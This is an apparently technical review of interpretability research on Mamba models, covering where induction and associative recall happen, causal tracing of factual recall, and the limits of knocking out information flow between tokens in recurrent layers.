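| Tokens between the two A's | State, layer 17 | State, layer 20 | $c$ at B | $c$ one token after B | $x$ at B | $x$ at A |
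|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| 32 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| 64 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 9.1 |
| 128 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Corrupting $c$ at B changed nothing, but corrupting it one token later removed the answer, so the information enters the state at the token after B. The results for $x$ show that this information comes from the two preceding tokens. The convolution combines B, from one position back, and A, from two positions back, in a single vector. The layer stores this combination and retrieves B when A appears again.

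Most of the joining of A and B happens in layer 17. If an earlier layer had already combined them and layer 17's convolution only passed the result along, a different A should also change $x$ at B in a way that matters. Wang and colleagues tested this and found changes between a drop of 1.5 and a rise of 0.7, far smaller than the drop of 8 to 11 at A itself.

The effect of layer 17's state barely depends on distance. With an average decay of 0.99 per token, what remains of a write would shrink by 70% between 8 and 128 tokens, so this layer probably retains the pair through much slower decay. Layer 20's effect falls by two-thirds over the same range. Layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances, more than layer 20 did, although Wang and colleagues describe it and the other remaining layers as mostly irrelevant.

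Effect sizes are not exactly comparable between columns. At a distance of 32, corrupting $c$ at one position lowered the logit by 16.8, but corrupting the whole state, which includes what $c$ wrote, lowered it by only 8.7. Wang and colleagues drew 128 new random sequences for each condition, which may explain part of this difference.

In transformers, two attention heads in different layers usually carry out induction. A previous-token head copies A to the position of B, and a later induction head finds that position when A appears again. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba uses the same algorithm, with the convolution in place of the previous-token head. Mamba's one-token delay differs from the transformer, however, which combines A and B at B.

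They also found the delay in a version of the names task with two people. Patching $c$ in every layer and position of Mamba-130m changed the logits at the tokens right after the names. Given this and the results from Mamba-370m, the delay is probably not specific to one model or to repeated random sequences.

All the patches in the table test whether a value is necessary. Wang and colleagues did not insert the clean pair into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient, and they did not trace how the model forms the query at the second A. Like Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, they do not know why the delay arises.

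### Associative recall and a misleading patch

In associative recall, the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and ends with one of the keys. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should answer "3". In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small models of several architectures from scratch on this task. Each prompt had 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 words. The architectures included ordinary attention, Mamba, and Based, which has a convolution layer followed by a linear attention layer.

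Most of the models had two layers, layer 0 and layer 1. To see how they solved the task, Arora and colleagues replaced the relevant key in the list, here the first "C", with a different one. The model could then no longer tell which value belonged to "C". They restored the clean input of layer 1 at one position at a time and measured the indirect effect. The position at which the answer returns gives a clue to what layer 0 has done:

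- If it returns at the value "3", layer 0 has attached the key to the value, and layer 1 only has to look up the pair. This is the two-step pattern of induction.
- If it returns at the final "C", the query, layer 0 has already found the answer.
- If it returns at the first "C", layer 1 still has to do all the work.

The table gives the results for prompts with 32 pairs, with the best accuracy for each architecture.

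| Model | Accuracy, two layers | Accuracy, one layer | Where restoring layer 1's input recovers the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | Fails | At the value, nearly always by 100% |
| Based | 99.1% | Fails | At the value |
| Mamba | 91.3% | 96.3% | Almost entirely at the query, but partly at the key in weaker models |

An earlier version of the paper concluded from this that Mamba does not learn induction but uses direct retrieval, in which the model connects the key to the value only when it reaches the query. The success of one-layer Mamba models seemed to confirm this, since attention and Based need two layers for their two steps.

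The layer's equations suggest a problem with this conclusion. At the query, the layer reads out the content $c_u$ of each earlier token $u$ in proportion to how well $B_u$ matches $C$ at the query. To return "3" for the query "C", the layer needs a position where $B_u$ represents "C" and $c_u$ contains "3". In layer 0, the input at each position represents only the token there, so without a convolution "3" would get the same weight whether it followed "C" or "F". The layer has to combine the key and the value before the state stores them, and in layer 0 only the convolution can easily do that.

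Patching inside layer 0 reversed the conclusion. Arora and colleagues found that, in the Mamba models that learned the task to some degree, the short convolution moves both the key and the value to the position of the next key. In the example, layer 0 joins "C" and "3" at "F", and the query then retrieves the stored pair. The revised paper counts this as induction because the model forms the association first and looks it up later.

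The original patches missed the association because both steps take place in the same layer, so layer 1's input contains only the finished result. Based also uses a convolution to join key and value, but it does so in layer 0 and looks them up in layer 1, so a patch between the layers can detect the intermediate step. The test therefore showed whether a model uses one layer or two, but not whether it uses induction or direct retrieval.

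Arora and colleagues patched each layer's output at the query in three-layer models. Mamba usually solved the task in layer 0, sometimes in the last layer and never in the middle one. It did not split the two steps across layers, even in these deeper models.

### How much recall depends on the convolution

When Arora and colleagues trained Mamba without its short convolution, it did not learn associative recall. Koren and colleagues found the same in a simplified one-layer model, which failed completely without the convolution but had nearly perfect recall with one over just two tokens.

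A second layer can replace the convolution in some tasks. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) tests whether models can estimate the probabilities of a random process from a sample in the prompt. One-layer Mamba learned the task with a convolution but failed without one, however wide the model was. Two-layer Mamba succeeded without one. A one-layer transformer also succeeded once it had a convolution on its keys, queries and values.

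Other evidence seems to conflict with this. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, report that Mamba's core is robust to the removal of the convolution or the output gate. In more than 3,000 training runs, they found that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates. A coarse search can miss this range and make a capable design look incapable. Missed learning rates might explain why some models with two or more layers fail without a convolution. They are a less convincing explanation for one-layer models, whose equations provide almost no way other than the convolution to join a key to its value.

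Okpekpe and Orvieto also looked for signs of induction in the training loss. In transformers, the loss often drops suddenly when induction heads form. One-layer Mamba models learned recall without such a drop, while a one-layer transformer showed one and still failed the task. A sudden drop, or the lack of one, is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism, and Mamba's smooth loss curves do not contradict what Arora and colleagues found by patching inside the layer.

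### When keys and values are not neighbors

A convolution over four tokens works well when each value directly follows its key, but natural text is less regular. Working out who ordered the fish in "Tom ordered the soup and Eve the fish" requires connecting words at varying distances. Arora and colleagues built a synthetic task with this property, called associative treecall. A random grammar generates a string of symbols with a tree structure, and the model must identify the parent of one symbol. Parent and child can be adjacent or several tokens apart.

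Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture on the main version of this task, which has 20 symbols and at most five per grammar rule. Restoring layer 1's input gave much the same pattern as before, with attention and Based recovering mainly at the value and Mamba at the query or the key. The baseline was different because some pairs are more common than others under the grammar, so a model can guess above chance even after the key has changed.

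Arora and colleagues then varied the size of the convolution. Mamba still learned the tree task with no convolution, or with one that covered only the current token. At a width of 256, it reached 93.4% without a convolution, and Based reached 92.2%. Patching now restored Mamba's performance mainly at the value, as it did for attention, so Mamba had spread induction over two layers. The mechanism that patching finds in Mamba therefore depends on which components the model was trained with, even when accuracy hardly changes.

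The experiments do not explain how Mamba with a convolution handles distant pairs. Recovery at the query shows that layer 0 has computed the answer, but the convolution's four-token window cannot join a parent to a child ten tokens away. Patches between layers were misleading for ordinary recall, so they may be misleading here too.

Arora and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the grammar's common pairs by withholding 20% of the possible query-answer pairs from training. Attention at a width of 256 scored 95.6% on familiar pairs and 68.1% on new ones. Mamba also generalized to new pairs, though less well than attention. Patches recovered the answer at largely the same positions for familiar and new pairs, so neither mechanism is merely memorization.

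### From small models to pretrained ones

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu studied retrieval in much larger pretrained models, including a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model and an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model. They describe a two-step mechanism that transformers and SSMs share. A gather head condenses a stretch of text into its last token, and an aggregate head then combines these summaries to find the answer. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the line break after each option can hold a summary of that option.

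To locate the two steps, they removed layers from the end of each model until MMLU accuracy collapsed, then restored the last layer removed and tested the remaining layers one at a time. Two layers were critical for MMLU but had little effect on scores on tests of general knowledge. In a shortened version of Llama-3.1-8B, disabling a single head in either layer reduced MMLU accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing.

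Bick, Xing and Gu contrasted their findings with the claim that SSMs use direct retrieval, and attributed the difference to the use of small models and synthetic tasks. The patches inside layer 0 narrow that difference, since both studies now describe a model that combines information first and retrieves it later. The remaining difference is that the small Mamba models do both steps in one layer, while the pretrained ones use two.

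### Patching at the right position

The table shows where information about a word or pair enters the state in each experiment.

| Study | Model | Task | Where it enters the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | Mamba-370m | Three names | One token after the name |
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-130m | Induction | One token after B |
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-130m | Two names | One token after the name |
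| Arora and colleagues | Small Mamba | Recall | At the next key, one token after the value |
| Koren and colleagues | Simplified one-layer Mamba | Recall | At the value |

The size of the convolution may explain the exception. Koren and colleagues analyzed a convolution over two tokens. At the value, it covers the key and the value, but one token later it covers the value and the next key. The model can therefore join the pair only at the value. With a convolution over three or four tokens, a model can join the pair at either position. This explains why the other models can join the pair one token later, but not why they tend to.

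The delay does no harm in these tasks. Even in the shortest possible sequence, "A B A", the layer doesn't have to retrieve the pair until the second A, the token right after B. It can store and retrieve the pair at that token because it updates its state before reading from it.

A researcher who patches only at the word itself can easily miss the mechanism. In the induction experiment at a distance of eight tokens, corrupting $c$ at B changed the logit by less than 0.01, while the same patch one token later lowered it by 9.7. The first result alone would suggest that layer 17 does not use B.

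To avoid this, one can patch $c$ or the write at the word and at each of the next three tokens, since a four-token convolution can carry information that far. A patch to $x$ or to the layer's input should stay at the word, because the convolution takes its input from there. If patching $x$ works at the word but patching $c$ works only at the next token, the convolution has moved the information. For a name of several tokens, the right position for $c$ may be inside the name, because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the write after the name's first token.

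Patches over several neighboring tokens can hide the delay. Yarden and colleagues replaced the step sizes at all ten digits of a phone number, which changed the writes at those ten positions. If the model stores each digit one token late, the patch still covers nine of the ten digits, so we can't infer from its success whether large Mamba-2 models have the same delay.

Other designs may store a word at a different position. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) describes a modified Mamba with a connection that carries the original token around the convolution and into the SSM. This version performed as well as transformers or better on a task that requires matching a sequence with its reverse. It can store a token at its own position without relying on the convolution, though nobody seems to have checked whether it does. In models that gather text at the end of a line, the useful position to patch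 can be many tokens after the word. Patching every position up to the query takes more runs than patching a few chosen tokens, but it doesn't require guessing the delay.

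## Causal tracing of factual recall in Mamba

Researchers developed causal tracing to study answers that a model has to supply from its weights. For example, the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" does not contain the answer "basketball", whereas the prompts for the names task, induction and associative recall all contain their answers.

### Early and late sites in GPT models

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer transformer. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". When they added noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle", the probability of the right answer fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points.

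Restoring the residual stream in the last layers at the last token of the prompt recovered the answer, as expected. Surprisingly, restoring it in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also helped. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of what the noise had removed. The region at the subject is now called the early site, and the region at the end of the prompt is called the late site.

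The effect at the early site came mainly from the feed-forward blocks (MLPs). Restoring their outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream at the last subject token while keeping the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

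Not every transformer fits this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) evaluated 17 models and found the early MLP site in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, the earliest attention layers had the larger effect at the last subject token. A difference between Mamba and one transformer may therefore not hold for transformers in general.

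### Tracing facts in Mamba-2.8b

Sharma and colleagues used 400 facts from six relations: the city a place is in, a country's capital, a person's occupation, an athlete's sport, a company's headquarters and a product's manufacturer. They paired each fact at random with another from the same relation that had a different subject and answer. They report the indirect effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted probabilities, so it is not directly comparable with the percentage points for GPT-2 XL.

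The table shows where patching had an effect when applied to the residual stream in single layers and to $s$, $g$ and $o$ in windows of ten layers.

| Restored value | Effect at the last subject token | Effect at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream $r$ | Strong in early to middle layers | Strong in late layers |
| Layer output $o$ | Strong | Strong |
| SSM output $s$ | Weak | Strong |
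| Output gate $g$ | Very weak | Weaker still |

Mamba's residual stream shows the same two sites as in GPT-2 XL, and $s$ behaves much like attention, but no component corresponds to the MLP. Sharma and colleagues ran the same tests on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, and its MLP outputs had an effect at the early site but not at the late one. In Mamba, only $g$ has a larger effect at the early site than at the late one, and that effect is too weak to account for factual recall.

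### Holding one path at its corrupted value

The early site in the residual stream has two possible explanations. The restored vector may already contain "basketball", or it may only identify Michael Jordan, in which case later layers still have to supply the sport. Both would bring the answer back. To separate them, Sharma and colleagues adapted the experiment in which Meng's group kept the MLP outputs corrupted. For $s$ at the last token of the name, it works as follows:

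1. Run the Pelé prompt and store $s$ at that token in every layer.
2. Run the Pelé prompt again, and replace the residual stream at that token in one layer with the value from the Jordan run.
3. During this second run, keep $s$ at that token at the stored Pelé values in all layers.
4. Compare the indirect effect with that of the same patch when $s$ is free to change.

They repeated this for $g$ and $o$, for every layer, and for the last token of the prompt. For example, if the patch alone has an indirect effect of 0.6, and the effect falls to 0.2 when $o$ stays corrupted, then two-thirds of the effect depends on what later layers add at that token.

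Holding $o$ makes the experiment easiest to follow. If the researcher restores the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$, the vector that enters a higher layer $m$ at the same token is

$$\tilde r^{(m)} = r^{(\ell),\text{clean}} + \sum_{k=\ell}^{m-1} o^{(k),\text{corrupted}}$$

Holding $o$ blocks further processing of the name at its own position, because nothing computed from Jordan's vector is added to that vector at this token. The higher layers can still write the vector's content to their states, where later tokens can read it.

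The table gives the results by the layer at which Sharma and colleagues restored the residual stream.

| Restored layer | Last subject token | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 27 or 28 | Strong effect, much weaker if $o$, $g$ or $s$ stays corrupted | Negligible effect |
| From there to about 46 | Strong effect that depends much less on $o$, $g$ or $s$ | Negligible effect |
| 47 to 50 | Negligible effect | Full effect, much weaker if $o$ or $s$ stays corrupted |
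| Above 50 | Negligible effect | Full effect |

This pattern suggests that the layers up to about layer 28 add information needed for the answer at the end of the name. After that, the vector there contains enough information for the answer, and the remaining layers only have to carry it to the end of the prompt. The transfer happens around layer 46, where the effect disappears at the name and jumps to 1.0 at the last token. Pythia shows a similar division, but Sharma and colleagues found it sharper in Mamba.

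The vector between layers 28 and 46 could contain many facts about Jordan, from which a later layer selects the sport, rather than the literal answer. Both prompts ask for a sport, so the experiment cannot distinguish a vector that holds only "basketball" from one that also holds Jordan's birthplace.

### Two different tests of the SSM output

Restoring $s$ and holding it corrupted measure different things. Copying the clean $s$ into the Pelé run at the last token also copies whatever information the layer has taken from Jordan's name. A strong effect from this is evidence that the SSM and the convolution before it carry information about the subject to that token.

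In the path experiment, all earlier tokens still come from the Pelé prompt, and so do their writes to the state. Restoring the residual stream at the last token can change $s$ there only through what the layer computes from that token: the step size, $B$, $C$ and the current input to the convolution. The loss of effect at layers 47 to 50 therefore means that the layers above still process the restored vector, partly through $s$, and not that the SSM would otherwise have fetched more information about Jordan from the name. Those layers may turn the vector into a form that the output step can use, or change how they read the Pelé state so that it interferes less.

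The same applies at the name. Holding $s$ corrupted at "Jordan" does not test whether the SSM carries "Michael" forward, because "Michael" is absent from the patched run either way. Any clean information about the first name must already be in the restored vector.

### Why no part of the layer acts only at the early site

At the last subject token, holding $o$ corrupted does the most damage, followed by $g$ and then $s$. The gate's rank is unexpected, since restoring it alone has hardly any effect. The product of $s$ and $g$, which can hide the effect of restoring either one alone, can explain this too. In one channel, with a prime for the corrupted values, the difference between the runs is

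$$s g - s' g' = (s-s')\,g' + s'\,(g-g') + (s-s')(g-g')$$

Restoring $s$ alone supplies only the first term on the right, and restoring $g$ alone supplies only the second. If the third term carries most of the useful signal, corrupting the gate ruins the result, even though restoring the gate alone helps little.

Sharma and colleagues instead subtract the indirect effects of $s$ and $g$ from that of $o$ and attribute the remainder to the output projection $W_o$. The remainder is large at the early site, while the effects at the late site cancel out. But $W_o$ is the same matrix in both runs and multiplies all three terms. Even if probabilities responded linearly to these changes, the subtraction would isolate the joint change in $s$ and $g$, not a contribution of $W_o$. Holding $o$ corrupted doesn't isolate $W_o$ either, because it also blocks the paths through $s$ and $g$.

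The layer's equations also suggest why Mamba has no component that works only at the early site. Suppose a layer receives nothing from other positions, so that the state before the current token is zero and the convolution sees only the current input. Its output is then

$$o_t = W_o\big[(D + \Delta_t\, C_t^\top B_t) \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(b + w_0 \odot x_t) \odot g_t\big]$$

This closely resembles the gated feed-forward block of many recent transformers, which also multiplies two projections of the same vector and projects the product back to the residual stream. A Mamba layer can therefore process a name in place much as an MLP does. But it does this with the same $s$, $g$ and $o$ that it uses to bring in information from other tokens, so patching any of them tests both functions at once.

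One could separate them by splitting $s$ into the part from the current token and the part from earlier tokens, then patching each. Sharma's group patched only the sum. If the current-token part had a strong effect only at the early site, it would be the missing counterpart to the MLP.

### How closely tracing can locate a fact

The windows limit how precisely the results for $s$, $g$ and $o$ can locate an effect. If layer 20 alone mattered, ten overlapping windows would contain it, and the map would show a band ten layers wide. A ten-layer window covers 31% of Pythia-2.8b's 32 layers but 16% of Mamba's 64, so Pythia's maps are coarser relative to the model's depth. Sharma and colleagues used windows in Pythia because restoring a single layer's output there produced hardly any visible pattern, which suggests that several layers contribute.

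Averages over 400 facts can also hide differences between prompts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring transformers, traces the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three prompts. Tracing located the fact at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". If Mamba varies as much, layer 28 is an average boundary, and we can infer little from it about where any one fact becomes available.

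The path experiment can also fail to detect a real contribution. In the Qwen models, Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention outputs had a strong effect, concentrated in the fourth layer, yet holding attention corrupted in those layers barely reduced the effect of a restored residual stream. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token, which showed that early attention did contribute. In Mamba, the losses below layer 28 are therefore better evidence than the lack of a large loss above it, because some processing at the name could continue after layer 28 without showing up in the test.

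A strong tracing effect also does not establish where the model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes the effect as an estimate of the information in a representation, judged by its influence on the probability of the right answer. That information may come from weights several layers below. For Mamba, tracing shows at most that the vector at the end of the name is sufficient to produce the right answer by about layer 28. The layers that made it sufficient are at or below that point, but tracing does not show whether changing their weights would change the fact.

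The transfer around layer 46 is also uncertain because Sharma's group patched $s$ rather than the recurrent state, and $s$ also depends on the convolution. In "Michael Jordan professionally played", the name may end only two or three tokens before the end of the prompt, which is within the convolution's reach. A layer could carry "basketball" that far while storing it in the state only briefly or not at all. Patching the state just before the last token would test this, as would adding a longer phrase between the name and the question.

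### Approximating a relation with a linear map

If the vector at the name already contains the relevant facts, a simple operation might be enough to extract one of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the computation from the subject's vector $\mathbf{s}$ to the answer with a linear map plus a constant:

$$F(\mathbf{s}) \approx \beta J \mathbf{s} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the residual stream at the last subject token in a chosen layer, not the SSM output. $J$ contains the derivatives of the model's output with respect to $\mathbf{s}$. The researchers averaged $J$ and $b$ over five examples of the relation and chose the scale $\beta$, the rank of $J$ and the layer by a search.

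The map reproduced more than half of the model's correct answers for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It did poorly in both models when a relation had many possible answers. Mamba therefore seems to store some kinds of facts in a form that one linear map can read, but most seem to need a more complicated readout, or at least one that can't be estimated from five examples.

### Whether other architectures show the same sites

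Sharma and colleagues suggest that processing text from left to right causes the early site, whatever the architecture. The model can first recognize a whole name at its last token, and recalling facts about it there makes them available to every later token. Finding the same pattern in two models is consistent with this explanation, but something else the models share could also cause it.

Models that do not read from left to right offer a better test of the suggestion that reading order concentrates recall at one point. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to models that fill in masked words and can use the text on both sides. Factual recall was spread over more layers and positions than in left-to-right models, and lower confidence in the answers did not explain the difference. This result fits the suggestion, although the two kinds of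 model also differ in training.

The evidence for other recurrent models is indirect. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) studied facts learned in training in Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, but they blocked information between tokens instead of restoring it. The subject's information reached the last token in the later middle layers of every model they tested, which is consistent with a late site. Their method does not show whether an early site exists. Mamba-2 also may not work like Mamba. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu looked for vectors that summarize a task from examples in the prompt, and they suspect that Mamba-2 learns from such examples by a different mechanism.

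No one seems to have published a causal trace of trained facts in RWKV or in a hybrid model. The closest work on hybrids, by Zeng and colleagues, uses a different method. They stopped Qwen3.5-9B after each of its 32 layers in turn and sent the result straight to the output step. The ability to retrieve a word from the prompt appeared suddenly when they included layer 19, an attention layer, while scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense rose gradually with depth. With only the first 24 layers, the model kept 94% of its retrieval score but 47% of its knowledge score, both measured relative to guessing.

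So trained knowledge in this model does not seem to depend on one attention layer the way retrieval from the prompt does. But some of the benchmarks also require reasoning, and truncating a model shows when an answer becomes readable at the end of the prompt, not where the model recalled it. A hybrid model could still have a sharp early site at the subject.

It is also unclear how a recalled fact would travel from the subject to the end of the prompt in a hybrid. Afendulev and colleagues had hybrid models read a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and then kept only the attention cache or only the recurrent states. The models correctly answered that "sleep" was not in the list when they had only the cache, but often answered that it was when they had only the states, which had preserved the topic but not the exact words. "Basketball" is closely associated with Michael Jordan and never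 appears in the prompt, so the states might carry it even though they fail at exact retrieval. Exchanging the states between the Jordan and Pelé prompts would test this.

Kale and colleagues designed a patch that could also show what information arrives at the late site. They copied the residual stream at the last token from a story in which the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office. They patched it into a story where the question is about another object and Alice is in the garden. If the model then favors "office", the vector carried a finished answer. If it favors "garden", the vector carried Alice's name and later layers looked up her location. Nemotron-H and Granite-4.0-H favored "garden" when patched just before the last attention layer and "office" when patched just after it.

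The same design would work for facts that Mamba learned in training. A researcher could copy the last token's vector from the prompt about Jordan's sport into a prompt that asks where Pelé was born. The answer "basketball" would mean that the vector already held the sport, while "Brooklyn" would mean that it identified Jordan and that later layers recalled his birthplace. Repeating the patch at each layer from 40 to 50 would show whether the sport or Jordan's identity arrives at the last token around layer 46.

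## Blocking information between chosen tokens

Causal tracing can show that a vector is sufficient to restore a fact, but not which token passed the information to which other token. A knockout tests this by blocking the path from one position to another and measuring how far the probability of the right answer falls. In a transformer, this takes a small change to the attention weights. The equivalent knockout in a recurrent layer blocks less information than it seems to.

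### Attention knockout in transformers

Geva, Bastings and colleagues developed the method on GPT-2 and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). An attention layer computes a matrix of weights, and the entry in row $q$ and column $k$ determines how much position $q$ takes from position $k$. Geva and colleagues block that path by setting the underlying match score to minus infinity in every head, which makes the weight zero and increases the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first token changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Every other position can still read position $k$.

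The experiment used about 1,200 facts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". It blocked the last token from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, which express the relation, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject afterward.

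Blocking a single layer may not be enough, because the information may already have moved in an earlier one, so Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once. Information can also reach the last token through a token in between. A large drop is evidence that the direct path matters, but a small drop doesn't show that the information isn't needed at the last token.

### The corresponding entry in a recurrent layer

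A recurrent state has no separate entry for token $k$, but the layer's equations determine how much of that token's contribution each later position reads. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll the recurrence and write the readout as a weighted sum over positions. With the direct term included, the SSM output of channel $e$ is

$$s_{q,e} = \sum_{k=1}^{q} \alpha_{q,k,e}\, c_{k,e} + D_e\, c_{q,e}$$

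$$\alpha_{q,k,e} = C_q^\top \Big[\exp\Big(A_e \sum_{u=k+1}^{q} \Delta_{u,e}\Big) \odot \Delta_{k,e} B_k\Big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ combines the write at $k$, the decay between $k$ and $q$, and the read direction at $q$. Each channel has its own matrix of these weights, so a layer of Mamba-2.8b has 5,120 matrices. The weights don't go through a softmax, so they can be negative, and setting one to zero leaves the others unchanged.

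Setting $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero in all channels is the closest counterpart to attention knockout. It changes only the readout at $q$, so other positions can still read what the layer stored at $k$. But the weight applies to $c_k$, which the convolution has already mixed from several tokens. The knockout therefore removes some information about the tokens just before $k$ and leaves what token $k$ contributed to $c$ at the next positions. The step size at $k$ also still affects how much older content survives until $q$.

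### The leak through the convolution

Sharma and colleagues tried this kind of knockout first, subtracting $\alpha_{q,k}c_k$ from $s_q$. In copying and factual recall tasks, Mamba-2.8b could often still use information from token $k$ at position $q$. They attribute this to the convolution, which covers four tokens and so also mixes $x_k$ into $c_{k+1}$, $c_{k+2}$ and $c_{k+3}$.

Suppose the convolution weights in one channel are 0.4 for the current token and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three before it, and ignore the nonlinearity. If $q$ gives equal weight to $k$ and the next three positions, zeroing the entry for $k$ leaves 60% of token $k$'s contribution. The share left could be larger in practice, since patching studies found that Mamba tends to store a word one position late.

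In prompts as short as the one about Michael Jordan, the convolution can also leak the name directly to the last token, bypassing the state.

Stopping the leak would also require subtracting token $k$'s share from the next three vectors. The SiLU function after the convolution makes this share hard to define. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the sum, the output is SiLU(2) = 1.76. Separately, they would give 0.73 each, for a total of 1.46, and the remaining 0.30 cannot be attributed to either token alone.

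In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) met the same obstacle when they split Mamba's output into contributions from individual tokens. Their approximation applies SiLU to each token's term separately, then sums each token's contributions across all the convolution taps. They also trained a version of Mamba without this SiLU, which makes the split exact, and report that it performed equally well on the tasks.

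Their copying task gives some idea of how much the SSM weights miss. The model must repeat a sequence, so the correct source of every copied token is known. For Mamba-2, the average precision in identifying the source was 0.49 with the weights of Ali and colleagues and 0.86 with one version of LaTIM. For the original Mamba, the scores were 0.36 and 0.41. LaTIM also includes the output gate and projection, so the convolution may account for only part of the difference.

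In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) also extend the attention matrix to most of the layer's components. They report that it explains Mamba's predictions better than the more limited formulation. Entries of such a matrix might be better targets for a knockout, but explaining an output well does not guarantee a clean intervention.

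### Averaging out a token

Sharma and colleagues instead blocked information about a token from reaching any later position. They replaced $x_k$ with the average of $x$ in the same layer over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The convolution and the state then receive nothing specific to token $k$ from that layer's input at $k$. The residual stream at $k$ still contains information about the token, so layers outside the blocked window can pass it to later positions.

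They used 700 facts from the same six relations as in their causal tracing and blocked ten neighboring layers at a time. They measured the change in the answer's probability relative to its original value.

| Tokens averaged out | Where the probability fell most |
|---|---|
| Tokens outside the subject | Early to middle layers, by up to 50% |
| All subject tokens | Early layers, and again in layers 43 to 48 |
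| Last subject token only | Around layers 20 and 21 |

The first dip for the subject probably occurs because the model has to combine the tokens of a name. The second dip is consistent with the transfer around layer 46 in the causal tracing results, although ten-layer windows locate it only roughly.

When Sharma and colleagues averaged out only the last subject token in very early layers, later layers seemed to compensate. The dip around layer 20 suggests that the model must recognize the whole name by then. After layer 30, the results resembled those from averaging out the whole subject but were weaker. One reason may be that the last token is not always the most informative. In "Eiffel Tower", for example, "Eiffel" identifies the subject better than "Tower".

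Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this method changes what all later tokens receive, so it cannot show that the last token in particular needed the information.

Averaging $x_k$ also changes the layer's output at $k$, because $s_k$ depends on $x_k$. The dip around layer 20 could therefore come from disrupting recall at the name, without changing what later tokens receive from it. To separate the two effects, a researcher could average $x_k$ but restore the layer's original output $o_k$. This would keep the name's residual stream intact in that layer, while later positions would still receive only the average.

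### Zeroing single entries

Endy and colleagues blocked information between chosen pairs of positions by setting the corresponding entries of the SSM's attention matrix to zero in the original Mamba, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba. They compared the results with attention knockout in GPT-2. They used 672 facts that all the models in the main comparison completed correctly, and blocked nine layers at a time. The receiving position was always the last token.

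| Blocked source | Mamba models | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Clear drop in late-intermediate layers | Clear drop in late-intermediate layers |
| Relation | Drop in later layers | Drop in very early layers, then a smaller effect |
| First token | No strong dependence | Strong dependence |
| Last token itself | In the original Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, a drop and then a sharp rise | No comparable rise |

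The result for the subject held across models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, and also in Llama 3 and Mistral. The main effect came about 70% of the way through the models. In Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers, that is around layer 45, close to the second dip that Sharma and colleagues found. The two teams blocked the subject's information in different ways, so their agreement is good evidence that it moves there.

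Averaging out the relation tokens did the most damage in early to middle layers, but cutting their direct link to the last token mattered only in later layers. The relation might spread between neighboring tokens early on and reach the last token indirectly, which would explain why cutting the early direct links had little effect.

The convolution may explain the late effect. The first word after the subject counts as a relation token, but $c$ at that position also contains the end of the subject, so zeroing that word's entry removes the subject's share too. Averaging out the word's $x$ keeps the subject's share, so it could have a much smaller effect in late layers. Neither team tested this. Blocking the first three relation tokens separately from the rest would show whether the late effect depends on what the convolution carries over from the subject.

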